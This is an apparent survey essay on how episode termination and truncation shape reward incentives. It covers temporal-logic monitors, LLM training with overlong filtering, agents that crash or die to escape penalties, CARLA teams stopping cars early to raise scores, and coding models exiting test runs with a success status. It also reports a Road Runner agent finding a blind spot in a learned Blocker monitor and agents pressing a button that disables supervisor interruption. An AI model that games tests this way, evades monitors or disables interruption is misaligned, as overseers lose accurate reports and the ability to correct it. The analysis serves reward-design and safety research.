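Rewarding the learner only when it fully satisfies the formula gives it little feedback in a long task. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces true and false with numbers between 0 and 1. A monitor updates the formula's value after each step, using the same minimum and maximum operations as robustness scores, and gives the learner that value as a reward.

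In Adalat and Belardinelli's method, once the agent violates a safety requirement, the monitor withholds the rewards of all the other formulas and gives a fixed reward, zero or negative, at every step for the rest of the trace. They intend this rule to cover both failures that end the episode and hazards that don't, such as a self-driving car running a red light. If the fixed reward is zero, an agent that has violated the requirement has nothing more to gain or lose from the formulas. If it is negative, the total penalty grows until the episode ends, so the agent has a reason to end it early. Suppose the fixed reward is −1 and the robot enters the zone at step 10. Its total penalty is 41 if it works on to step 50, but only 2 if it takes the stairwell at the next move. If entering the zone had ended the episode, the penalty would have been 1.

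The monitors can also express a time penalty. For Acrobot, in which a two-part pendulum has to swing up to a target height, one specification rewards F reach_goal with 10 and gives G true a weight of −1. G true holds at every step, so the agent loses 1 per step until the episode ends. In Acrobot, the designer wants an early ending because reaching the target ends the episode. In a task where the agent can end the episode by leaving through a stairwell, the same penalty would give it an incentive to leave.

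A monitor evaluates the formula after every step as though that step were the last. For nested formulas such as F G p, only the most recent label matters, as in the patrol example. The specification for CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, includes F G reach_goal. On an infinite trace, this would require the cart to reach the goal position and stay there forever. With the monitor, this part of the reward depends only on the cart's current position.

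Adalat and Belardinelli compared these graded monitors with true-or-false ones in twelve environments. The graded monitors had higher average task completion in all of them except Frozen Lake. Task completion is a score, hidden from the agent, that is computed at the final step, whether the episode ended in success, another termination or a truncation. Because it measures the state in which the agent finished, it can't show whether either kind of monitor made agents finish sooner.

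### After the end of an infinite trace

Some designers write their formulas for infinite traces, and these formulas need labels for the steps after an episode terminates. In the theory of decision processes, an episode that terminates enters an absorbing state, which repeats forever and gives zero reward. Both Towers et al. and Pardo et al. describe termination this way. This convention determines the rewards after termination but doesn't specify the labels.

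A natural choice is to repeat the last label, much as Alpern and Schneider repeat the final state of a program that halts. This rule suits planning well because the world usually stays as the plan left it if nothing else happens. Bauer and Haslum study the rule for planning in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* (2010) and show that every equivalence between formulas that holds on infinite traces also holds under it. For example, ¬X p and X ¬p mean the same thing again, because the last step now has a copy of itself as its successor.

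Repeating the label therefore removes the difference between strong and weak next. A robot that ends its run right after opening a door now violates G(open → X close) with either kind of next, because the repeated label {open} doesn't contain *close*. A robot that ends its run in the stairwell can still satisfy G ¬zone, because the repeated label doesn't contain *zone*.

Whether a requirement holds after termination depends on how the absorbing state is labeled. If its label is empty, meaning that every fact is false, G ¬zone still holds after a crash, but a requirement such as "always upright" fails after every termination, including a successful one.

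The logic and the learner can also disagree about the absorbing state. Suppose G ¬zone pays 1 at every step until the first violation, the discount factor is 0.99, and the robot has no time limit. Working for ever is then worth

0.98 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 32.9

If the absorbing state gives no reward, which is the usual convention, taking the stairwell at once has a value of 1, and the robot should work. But the repeated label still satisfies the formula. If the designer therefore keeps rewarding the robot at every step after the end, taking the stairwell at once has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, and the robot should leave. The formula, labels and risk are the same in both cases, and only the reward after the end differs.

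### Running out the clock

An agent can also avoid a bad verdict by not finishing the episode. This works when the training system leaves truncated episodes out of the update, so the agent learns nothing from them.

During training, a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the system cuts it off at a maximum length. Some training methods estimate values along the way and could bootstrap at the cut. Others compare several attempts at the same problem and raise the probability of those that score above the group's average, called the baseline. These methods have no estimate of what an unfinished answer would have been worth. They can count it as a failure, which penalizes sound reasoning for being long, or leave it out. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call leaving it out overlong filtering. They found that it made training more stable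 and raised their model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%. They also added a penalty that grows as an answer approaches the length limit.

Leaving an attempt out has the same direct effect on the update as giving it a score equal to the baseline. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Two are right and score 1, four are wrong and score 0, and two reach the length limit.

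| Treatment of the two unfinished attempts | Baseline | Right answer | Wrong answer | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Leave out | 0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 |

The last three columns give each attempt's score relative to the baseline. When the system leaves out unfinished attempts, not finishing is worse than a right answer but better than a wrong one. Training makes wrong answers less likely, and some of the probability they lose can go to attempts that never finish. For example, with fixed scores of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and no baseline, an omitted attempt counts as 0, so a model that has less than a 50% chance of being right gets a higher expected score by not finishing.

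The warehouse robot could use the same escape. Suppose it must satisfy G ¬zone ∧ F delivered, is judged when it leaves through the stairwell, and enters the zone at step 4. After that, nothing the robot does can make the formula true. If it leaves, the training system records a failure, but if it keeps working until the time limit at step 50, the system discards the episode, including the violation. An evaluator who discards unfinished runs makes a similar mistake, but that only distorts the reported success rate, while discarding them during training changes what the robot learns.

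This argument follows from the update rule, so it shows the direction of the incentive but not how often trained models act on it. The gain Yu and colleagues measured is evidence that leaving out truncated attempts can improve overall accuracy. The risk should be greatest where an agent can detect that it is about to fail and can easily keep going, as the robot can after step 4.

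## When do learning agents prefer death or a crash to going on?

An agent receives no further reward after an episode terminates, so its return from that point is zero. An agent that maximises expected return therefore prefers to end the episode whenever every way of continuing has a negative expected return. This was true of the warehouse robot when the designer's only reward was −1 for each step in the zone, because working had a value of −2 and the stairwell had a value of 0.

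An agent maximizes the sum of the rewards still to come, so it will accept penalties on the way to a larger reward. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 1 for a delivery and doesn't discount future rewards. If the delivery takes ten steps with a total expected penalty of 0.2, going on has an expected return of 0.8, and the robot delivers the parcel. After that only penalties remain, so it takes the stairwell. If the designer then raises the penalty for the zone to 10 to make the robot more careful, the expected penalty over ten steps rises to 2, which is more than the delivery reward, so the robot leaves at its first move and delivers nothing.

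### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same constant c to every reward makes no difference to an agent whose episodes never end or always have the same length, because every policy's return changes by the same amount. That amount is c/(1 − γ) for an endless run with discounting and 50c for 50 undiscounted steps. If the agent can end the episode, the constant adds nc to the undiscounted return of a policy that keeps it going for n steps, so a positive c favors longer episodes and a negative c favors shorter ones.

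With −1 for each step in the zone and no discounting, the robot's expected returns are:

| Constant added to every reward | Stairwell at first move | Works to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

The robot's choice flips when the constant passes about 0.02, the average penalty per step. Nothing about the warehouse or the zone has changed.

Simulated walking tasks often include such a constant, called a survival bonus, which the character receives at every step unless it has fallen. Reda and colleagues trained characters with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 and tested them all without the bonus. A bonus of 1 clearly gave the best results. With no bonus, even a basic gait was too hard for the learner to discover. They also describe a character that balanced but never stepped forward, and a survival bonus rewards only balancing.

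### A theoretical agent that seeks death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that shifting the reward scale can turn an agent from avoiding death to seeking it. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of a general learner that no computer could run, and AIμ, a variant that knows its true environment from the start. At each step the agent acts and then receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. The probabilities that the environment model gives to the possible percepts may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, meaning that no percept arrives and the agent never acts again. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, the agent dies at that step with probability 0.1.

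The value of an action is a sum over the percepts that may follow it, so death adds nothing to the sum. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death led to an absorbing state with a reward of zero (their Theorem 5). Two results about AIμ follow:

- If no reward is negative, and at least one available action has a value other than zero, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death (Theorem 7).
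- If every reward is negative, AIμ takes such an action whenever one is available (Theorem 8).

Both proofs compare the value of living with zero, the value of death. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and on a scale from −1 to 0 it is the best. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of every life but leaves the value of death at zero, because that zero is not part of the reward function. A designer can avoid this by adding an explicit death state whose reward is shifted along with the others.

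The theorems don't cover actions that only might kill the agent, or rewards of mixed sign, for which the agent has to compare whole returns. Martin and colleagues also warn that it would be naive to expect every agent to behave like theirs. Still, they see a possible safety device in Theorem 8, because an agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough, before it could improve itself further. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to self-destruct.

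AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is. Each step it survives makes a safe environment look more probable, and only its own death could correct the estimate. As it goes on surviving, its estimate of the probability of death therefore tends to zero, even in a risky environment. Agents that train in episodes avoid this problem because the training system resets them after every termination, so they can experience thousands of deaths and learn accurately that a death is worth zero.

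### Turning formulas into penalties

A common way to train an agent on a safety requirement is to charge it for violations. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, do this for specifications that arrange formulas of signal temporal logic in a tree, with instructions such as "reach A, then B" or "reach A while avoiding C". Their main reward is the change in the specification's robustness from one step to the next. Once the agent has violated an "always" formula, nothing it does can raise that formula's minimum, so this reward no longer guides it back to safety. They therefore add a penalty at every step for each safety formula φ:

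β × min(0, robustness of φ at the current step)

The penalty is zero while the agent is safe and grows with the depth of the violation. It accumulates for as long as the agent is in violation, so the agent has a reason to leave the zone quickly. Falling down a stairwell inside the zone would stop the penalty even sooner by ending the episode. A robot ten metres inside that walks out at one metre per step accumulates a penalty of (9 + 8 + … + 1)β = 45β, and none if it steps into a stairwell beside it.

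If the whole specification is a single safety formula and the designer doesn't discount, neither term can be positive, so continuing can never yield more reward than stopping. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner define their traces up to a fixed horizon, so this matters only if the environment lets the agent end the episode sooner. They report no agent that ended an episode early. A reach requirement in the tree changes the sum, because the agent earns reward when progress towards the goal raises the robustness.

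Designers can also penalize the agent for each step on which an obligation is pending. Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 0.1 per step after each coffee request until it serves the coffee, which takes five steps. The total penalty is 0.5 if it serves the coffee and 0.1 if it leaves at once, so it leaves, even though a trace that ends with an open request violates G(request → F coffee). Similarly, if a robot receives a penalty of 0.1 per step until it makes a delivery that takes ten steps, the total is 1 for delivering and 0.1 for taking the stairwell. The robot takes the stairwell and fails F delivered.

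For these two requirements, only the penalty gives the robot a reason to leave. A robot rewarded only for the final verdict would serve the coffee and deliver the parcel. With the penalty, it serves the coffee only if the designer adds a reward of more than 0.4 for doing so, and delivers the parcel only if the added reward is more than 0.9. For G ¬zone, the verdict and the penalty both give the robot a reason to leave.

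### A pendulum that stops the cost

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) documents a case in a simple control problem, keeping a pendulum upright. The cost at each step is the pendulum's squared angle from upright plus a term for torque. The paper plots the total cost of different policies with and without a rule that ends the episode when the angle exceeds 2.0 in either direction.

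Termination removed a false optimum in which the pendulum hangs straight down, because the pendulum could no longer get there. But it created another, a policy that drives the pendulum past the limit so that costs stop accumulating. A bonus for every step before the end, or a penalty for ending, reduced the problem. Replacing the costs with rewards between 0 and 1 also helped and needs no bonus to tune, but it made optimisation slower in other tests. The researchers felt that earlier work had not sufficiently stressed the danger of combining termination with negative rewards.

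The exit in this problem is a local optimum, so small changes to the policy only make it worse, even though a better policy exists. The plots show that a learner can get stuck there, but not how often this would happen.

### Imitators that finish early or go in circles

In adversarial imitation learning, the designer supplies recordings of an expert in place of a reward function. A classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward for steps that the discriminator takes for the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimate that a step came from the expert, the common reward formulas differ in sign:

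| Reward for a step | Sign | Built-in bias |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | always positive | keep the episode going |
| log D | always negative | end the episode |
| log D − log(1 − D) | positive if D is above 0.5, negative if below | depends on the stage of training |

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced failures of these methods to the absorbing state at the end of an episode, which implicitly gets a reward of zero whatever the expert did. With the mixed formula in the last row, an untrained agent earns negative rewards on most steps because the discriminator easily recognises them as the agent's. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents then commonly end episodes early to avoid further penalties instead of imitating the expert, but they did not report how often.

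The always-positive reward has the opposite fault, which they illustrate with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent could go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for the step from 1 to 2, about 0.48 for the step to the goal, and roughly nothing for the step back (with logarithms to base 10). With γ = 0.99, the expert's path returns 0.77 and the detour returns 1.06. The expert's path would return more only if the reward for the step from 1 to 2 were less than 0.01.

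Kostrikov and colleagues tested the effect of a constant reward on Hopper, a one-legged robot. They replaced the trained discriminator with one that always gave D = 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step, whatever it did. The agent also had no demonstrations. It still reached about 1,000 points per episode on the task's own score, roughly a third of the expert's result and more than an agent that copied the expert's actions directly. Much of what looks like successful imitation on such a task may therefore come from rewarding the agent for keeping the episode going. If the reward had been log D, the same discriminator would have given a negative reward at every step, and the best policy would have been to end the episode by falling over at once.

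With the always-positive reward and 600 human demonstrations, the agent completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour in two tasks for a simulated robot arm. One task was to reach a block as fast as possible, and the other was to push one block next to another.

To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues propose having the discriminator score the absorbing state too. They mark this state with an extra input and add it to the end of every terminated run, both the expert's and the agent's. Reaching it then earns a good reward if the expert's runs end at the goal, and a bad one if the expert keeps going and only the agent's runs end early. With this change, the agent quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations on the robot arm.

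### Dying to replay a level

In the Atari game *Road Runner*, agents learned to kill themselves to score more points. The player runs from a coyote and scores by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. An agent that dies at the right moment on Level 1 has to repeat part of that level, where it earns more than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) call this the Score Exploit in *Trial without Error* and say that no human player would stay stuck in it.

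The robot in the stairwell leaves because the rest of its episode is worth less than zero. When the *Road Runner* agent dies, play continues and it can still earn points on Level 1, so death isn't worth zero. The agent chooses whichever of two ways to continue earns more points, so it can have a reason to die even if every reward is positive. It violates the safety requirement "never die on Level 1" to score higher, whereas the robot satisfies its safety requirement by leaving.

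Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent all deaths on Level 1. For about four and a half hours, a human watched the agent play and replaced each action that would have led to a death. A neural network, the Blocker, was then trained to imitate the human's decisions and took over. An early version kept deaths rare at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The agent had found a new form of the exploit, in which it ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where the Blocker apparently did not detect the danger, and waited there for the coyote.

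The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for an agent without oversight.

A high death rate alone doesn't show that an agent prefers to die. The early Blocker also let through several bursts of deaths before the new exploit appeared, but Saunders and colleagues counted these as ordinary failures because rewards fell during them. In another test, they let the agent die but set the penalty 15,000 points above the best return it could earn. Deaths became less frequent but didn't stop, and at times the agent got stuck with a policy that killed it quickly and brought huge penalties. In Pong, where they had forbidden the agent to enter one part of the screen, they traced similar relapses to forgetting. The agent stopped trying to enter that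 part only when they turned off both learning and random choice.

### Violations that cut the future short

Many designers use the end of an episode as a punishment. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to copy recorded movements, ends the episode when a character falls and gives it zero reward for the remaining time. This discourages falling if the character would have earned positive reward by staying on its feet. Ending the episode also keeps the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground.

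If every violation ends the episode, the agent never practises recovering from one. *CaT* (2024), a method for legged robots, instead gives each violation a probability δ, larger for worse violations, that the agent loses its future rewards. The robot keeps walking after a violation, but the learning algorithm multiplies the current reward by 1 − δ.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of such methods. Each step has a continuation probability α, which is 1 when the agent respects all limits and lower when it violates one. The learner multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor by α, so a violation shrinks the current reward and all later ones. The theory assumes that rewards are never negative.

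With a reward of 0.1 at every step and γ = 0.99, an agent that never violates a limit has a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If it violates one at every step with α = 0.5, its return is 0.05/(1 − 0.495), or about 0.1, so the violations remove about 99% of its return. With a reward of −0.1, the same formulas give −10 for the agent that never violates a limit and about −0.1 for the one that always does, so the intended punishment lets the agent escape most of the penalties. The agent doesn't need to reach a stairwell to do this, because violating a limit has nearly the same effect on its return as ending the episode.

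Milosevic and colleagues also derive the exact effect of adding a constant κ to every reward. The objective, scaled by 1 − γ, rises by κ times the agent's probability of survival, so the constant directly rewards survival. Survival here means that the continuation process is still running at a randomly drawn time, with later times less likely according to γ.

They used this in a simulator of human muscles and bones, where three model bodies with 18, 22 and 90 muscles had to walk with little effort while respecting limits on speed, joint torque and other quantities. The reward was 1 minus effort, where the 1 rewards survival. If the reward were only minus effort, survival would earn nothing and violating the limits would reduce the total effort penalty. One version of their method learned to walk stably within 5 to 10 million steps on all three bodies. On the largest, it matched human movement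 about as closely as an established method did (62.9% against 64.6%), and it reached its best result after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the established method.

Safety Gymnasium, a set of benchmark tasks that score reward and safety cost separately, gives both positive and negative rewards. Milosevic and colleagues therefore added a fixed positive constant to the rewards during learning, but reported the original rewards. Across eight tasks, their methods cut safety costs substantially compared with an unconstrained learner and kept competitive rewards. On the CarButton task, however, one of their methods with a fixed penalty strength either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. A positive reward scale makes violations unattractive, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within a given safety budget.

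### Agents trained on temporal formulas

The pendulum minimised a cost, the imitators followed a learned reward and the *Road Runner* agent collected points, so none of them ended an episode to make a temporal formula true. Searches turned up no experiment in which an agent trained on a temporal-logic objective ended its episode to satisfy that objective. The incentive to do so is provable for safety formulas, but how readily learners act on it is an open empirical question.

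Bacchiani's closest example is the agents that never triggered the request in a response requirement, but those agents could not end an episode early. Another of Bacchiani's tests, Safe Interruptibility, has a supervisor who may interrupt the agent on its way to a goal and a button that disables the interruption. Agents trained on the ordinary task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 runs. Agents trained on F goal ∧ G ¬button never pressed it. They accepted the risk of being interrupted and satisfied the formula with probability 0.5, the highest possible given the chance of interruption.

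In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, the trained networks generate whole runs, including a marker for the end of the trace. A trace without the marker counts as unfinished and fails every formula. For G ¬bomb, the part of the training objective that rewards satisfaction therefore favours an early marker. The other part rewards matching recorded runs, which discourages ending them early. Satisfaction rates alone aren't enough to determine which part had the stronger effect.

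A direct test would need few changes to an existing benchmark. Of the tasks Bacchiani trained agents on, only Water Tank has a formula without "eventually". The controller must keep the water between two levels and not switch modes too quickly. Agents trained on this formula satisfied it almost every time over the full horizon. If they also had a *stop* action, they could satisfy it with certainty by stopping at the first step, provided the tank starts within its limits. The gain in probability would be small, but stopping should be much easier to learn than controlling the tank. Comparing agents with and without the action would measure how often learners use it.

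## Did driving agents score higher by stopping early?

In the 2024 CARLA Leaderboard challenge, at least two leading teams programmed their cars to park after one or two kilometres of a ten-kilometre route, because the scoring rule gave more points for parking than for driving on. The Leaderboard is a public competition in which driving programs follow set routes through simulated traffic in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One term of the score behaves much like the temporal requirement "always no infraction", although the teams used no temporal formulas and their cars did not learn to stop. One of the teams also measured the same car with and without the stop.

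### A penalty that multiplies

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the driving score for a route as the percentage of the route completed times an infraction penalty. The penalty starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a factor, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The leaderboard averages the scores over all routes.

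On long routes these factors compound. *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning* (Zimmerlin, 2024) gives the example of a car that hits another vehicle in one traffic scenario out of five. On a route with 93 scenarios, it would have about 19 collisions and score 100 × 0.6¹⁹, or 0.006, even if it reached the destination. If it parked after a tenth of the route with two collisions, it would score 10 × 0.6² = 3.6.

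A car can end a route early by taking no action for 180 simulated seconds, after which the simulator moves on to the next route. This adds no infraction penalty, so the car loses only the credit for the distance it didn't drive.

### The best place to stop

Suppose infractions accumulate evenly along the route. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the share of it that the car drives, and I the factor by which the penalty shrinks per kilometre. Then

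score(x) = 100 · x · I^(xL)

The first x rewards progress, and the power of I punishes the infractions that come with it. The derivative is

100 · I^(xL) · (1 + xL · ln I)

Since I is below 1, ln I is negative, and the derivative falls to zero at

x* = −1 / (L · ln I)

In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) estimated I = 0.43 for their own car. With L = 10.295, the average length of the official test routes, x* is 1/(10.295 × 0.844) = 0.115. To score highest, the car should stop after 11.5% of the route, or 1.18 km. The formula gives a score of 4.2 for stopping there and 0.02 for driving to the destination.

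The best stopping distance in kilometres, −1/ln I, doesn't depend on the length of the route, so the same car should stop at 1.18 km whether the destination is 5 or 50 km away. The penalty at the best stopping point is 1/e, or about 0.37, for every car. Stopping early raises the score whenever driving the full route would bring the penalty below that. Two vehicle collisions are enough (0.6² = 0.36). For routes of 10.295 km, the condition is I < 0.907, and Zimmerlin notes that the top entries were all far below that threshold.

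As Zimmerlin also points out, infractions are discrete events and are not evenly spaced. A factor of 0.43 corresponds to 1.65 vehicle collisions per kilometre. If collisions happen at random at this average rate, each kilometre multiplies the expected penalty factor by e^(−1.65 × 0.4) = 0.52 instead of 0.43, because stretches with few collisions raise the average. The best distance is then about 1.5 km. The exact optimum is therefore uncertain, but it is still a small part of the route.

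### What the stop was worth

Zimmerlin and colleagues entered a car that runs on TransFuser++, a neural network that drives using a camera and a laser scanner. They used the speed sensor to track the distance driven and set the target speed to zero after 1.5 km. They chose 1.5 km instead of 1.18 km because the secret test routes seemed to have fewer scenarios per kilometre than the public routes they had used to estimate I.

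They tested stopping early on the 20 public validation routes in Town13, a simulated town. The routes average 12.4 km. The figures are means over three evaluations. They also trained a version of the agent without any data from Town13, which allows a fairer test of how it drives in an unfamiliar place.

| Training data | Programmed stop | Route completed | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
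| All towns | no | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| All towns | yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Town13 withheld | no | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Town13 withheld | yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping early multiplied the score by about five in the first case and by three and a half in the second, although the car drove no better. Without the stop, the version that had never seen Town13 completed less of the route than the version trained there, yet scored slightly higher. The difference of 0.12 is too small to mean much, but a rule that encouraged good driving should have given the version trained on Town13 a clearly higher score.

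The winner of the sensors track in 2024 stopped early too. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, programmed their car to park after a set distance, but only when it was steering nearly straight, so that it wouldn't stop in a junction and get hit. Its official score was 3.93 with a stop at 1,300 metres, 4.49 at 1,800, 6.87 at 2,100 and 6.35 at 2,400. The runner-up, TransFuser++, scored 5.18, so the winner would have come second with either of the two shorter distances.

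These scores are noisy. Three further submissions with the 2,100-metre stop scored 5.5, 6.8 and 5.3, and three with the 2,400-metre stop averaged almost the same. The advantage over the shorter distances is larger, but each of those scores comes from a single submission.

Zimmerlin and colleagues observe that no good entry completed more than about 18% of the test routes on average, and conclude that all the good entries stopped early "either explicitly or implicitly". A car that crashes and gets stuck also has a low completion rate, so for teams that described no stop, a low rate isn't evidence that they stopped deliberately.

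In both documented cases, competitors worked out that stopping early would raise the driving score and wrote the rule by hand. The networks had learned by imitating an expert driver and never received the score as a reward. The results therefore show that stopping early raised the score, but not that a learning agent would discover this.

### How close is this to "always no infraction"?

The infraction penalty has the same form as the warehouse robot's probability of satisfying G ¬zone, 0.98ⁿ, so driving further can never raise it. A car that never moves has the best possible penalty, 1. If every infraction had a factor of zero, the penalty would equal the verdict on G ¬infraction, which is 1 for a trace without infractions and 0 for any other.

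Credit for route completion gives the car a reason to keep driving for a while, just as "eventually delivered" gave the robot a reason to keep working for ten steps. But the driving score gives credit for every metre, while the robot got no credit for a partial delivery. The car therefore does best to stop when the gain from the next metre no longer outweighs the expected loss from infractions, even if it hasn't reached its destination. A car that parked at 1.18 km would fail G ¬infraction ∧ F destination because it never reached the destination.

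Safety violations also lower the score by degrees. A single violation makes G ¬zone permanently false, but a car that has hit another vehicle keeps 60% of its penalty factor and can still raise its score by driving on.

### Judging by infraction rate

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed replacing the number of infractions in each exponent with the number per kilometre driven. The normalized driving score is then approximately 100 · x · I. At a constant infraction rate, this score rises linearly until the end of the route.

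In Zimmerlin's test, stopping at 1 km raised the old score from 0.70 to 4.81 and lowered the normalized score from 5.02 to 0.98. The normalized score also ranked the two versions of TransFuser++ as expected. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) lists 4.94 for the version trained on all towns and 2.12 for the one trained without Town13.

The proposal assumes that the infraction rate measured so far is a fair estimate of how the car drives, which is wrong after a lucky start. A car that drives the first 2 km of a 12.4 km route without an infraction has a measured rate of zero. If it parks there, it scores 16, about three times the 5.02 that the same model averaged when it kept driving. Stopping early gains this much partly because the team made the penalty factors five times smaller (0.12 instead of 0.6 for a vehicle collision) to keep scores in the old range. With the original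 factors, a typical car would score higher by continuing.

### The formula in Leaderboard 2.1

The organisers chose a different repair. CARLA announced that from March 2025 a new version of the leaderboard would change the infraction penalty, because participants were no longer trying to complete the route but "to find out the best possible moment to stop". CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* give the new penalty as

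P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ · nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is a coefficient for their severity. The organisers call this a linear penalty, although strictly only the denominator is linear. The first infraction costs about as much as before, but later ones cost far less:

| Infraction | Coefficient c | Penalty after one (2.0 / 2.1) | Penalty after ten (2.0 / 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
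| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.001 / 0.09 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.7 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.006 / 0.13 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.6 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.01 / 0.14 |
| Running a red light | 0.4 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.03 / 0.20 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.11 / 0.29 |

To check whether an early optimum remains, let s be the total of the coefficients that a car collects per kilometre. At a constant rate, the score and its derivative are

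score(x) = 100x / (1 + sLx)

score′(x) = 100 / (1 + sLx)²

The derivative is always positive, so the score rises all the way to the destination, however badly the car drives. For a car with 1.65 vehicle collisions per kilometre, s is about 1.16, and the two formulas compare as follows on a route of 10.295 km:

| Share of the route driven | Score under 2.0 | Score under 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 4.2 | 4.9 |
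| 50% | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 7.8 |

Stopping early doesn't raise the expected score when collisions are random either. If a car is expected to hit λ pedestrians over the full route, its expected score after completing a share x of the route is 100(1 − e^(−λx))/λ, which increases with x over the whole route. The same is true of the other infractions, since none has a coefficient above 1.

Stopping early can still raise the score after a lucky start. Suppose the car drives its first 2 km without an infraction, which happens about once in 27 routes at this rate. It scores 19.4 if it stops there, but about 9 if it drives on and has its usual 14 or so collisions. Stopping can also raise the score just before a stretch that is much harder than the road so far.

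This is harder to exploit than the old scoring was. Under Leaderboard 2.0, past infractions reduced the scores for stopping and for continuing by the same proportion, so they didn't change the best stopping distance, and a designer could set it in advance. Under 2.1, the best choice depends on the record so far, so the car would have to detect its own infractions. CARLA's change removes the reward for stopping at a fixed distance when infractions come at a steady rate, but some incentive to stop early remains.

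### Results since the change

In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) used the 2.1 formula on the Town13 routes and turned off early stopping for every model. TransFuser++ completed 39.3% of the route and scored 4.44. With an extra input that estimates collision risk, it completed 41.9% and scored 5.07. Completion, infraction penalty and score all improved, as they should when a car drives better. Koran and colleagues used the validation routes because the official test server was inactive, so their scores aren't leaderboard results.

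Their experiment doesn't measure how stopping early would score under the new formula, but an older result allows a rough estimate. The version of TransFuser++ trained without Town13 scored 3.73 under the old formula when it stopped early. Those short drives would score about the same or somewhat higher under the new formula, which penalizes single infractions almost as before and repeated ones less. Driving on scored 4.44, which isn't much higher. The two teams' models and setups differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that weak drivers gain little by continuing, even though stopping no longer multiplies their score. One reason is that many of them get stuck after a collision and never reach the later part of the route.

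Researchers haven't settled on one metric. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of safety-critical scenarios, uses the 2.1 penalty, while Gerstenecker and colleagues use the normalized score on the long validation routes. Their planner, which gets the positions of other road users directly from the simulator, scored 28.6 and completed 90.6% of the route.

*BLUE* (2026) also uses the multiplying penalty on Longest6 v2, a benchmark with 36 shorter routes of one to two kilometres. On a 1.5 km route, stopping early raises the score only if I is below about 0.51, compared with 0.907 on the official test routes. The planner of Gerstenecker and colleagues scored 74.7 on this benchmark and completed 98.8% of the route, so its average penalty was far above 0.37, the level below which stopping early would help. A much worse driver could still raise its score by stopping early.

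## Do coding and tool-using agents pass by ending the run early?

Coding models have learned to pass automated tests by ending the test run before any test could fail. People wrote the early stop by hand in the driving challenge after working out that it would help, whereas these models learned it through reinforcement learning. However, in both experiments described below, the researchers first told the models about the trick, in a prompt or in training documents. They also rewarded the models for passing tests, not for satisfying a temporal formula.

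Here, the agent submits a program that ends the evaluator's test run early. The shortened trace is therefore the sequence of tests, not the agent's own work.

### How a run without tests can pass

A test harness runs a program on a set of inputs and checks each output with an assertion, a statement that raises an error if the output is wrong. When a process ends, it returns a number called the exit status to the operating system. By convention, zero means success. Test software normally returns zero if it ran every test and none failed. Some harnesses read only this number.

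The tested program often runs in the same process as the tests. If the program ends that process with a success status before the first assertion runs, no test fails, and the harness reports a pass. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lists exiting early with a success status among the known ways coding agents earn a reward without doing the task.

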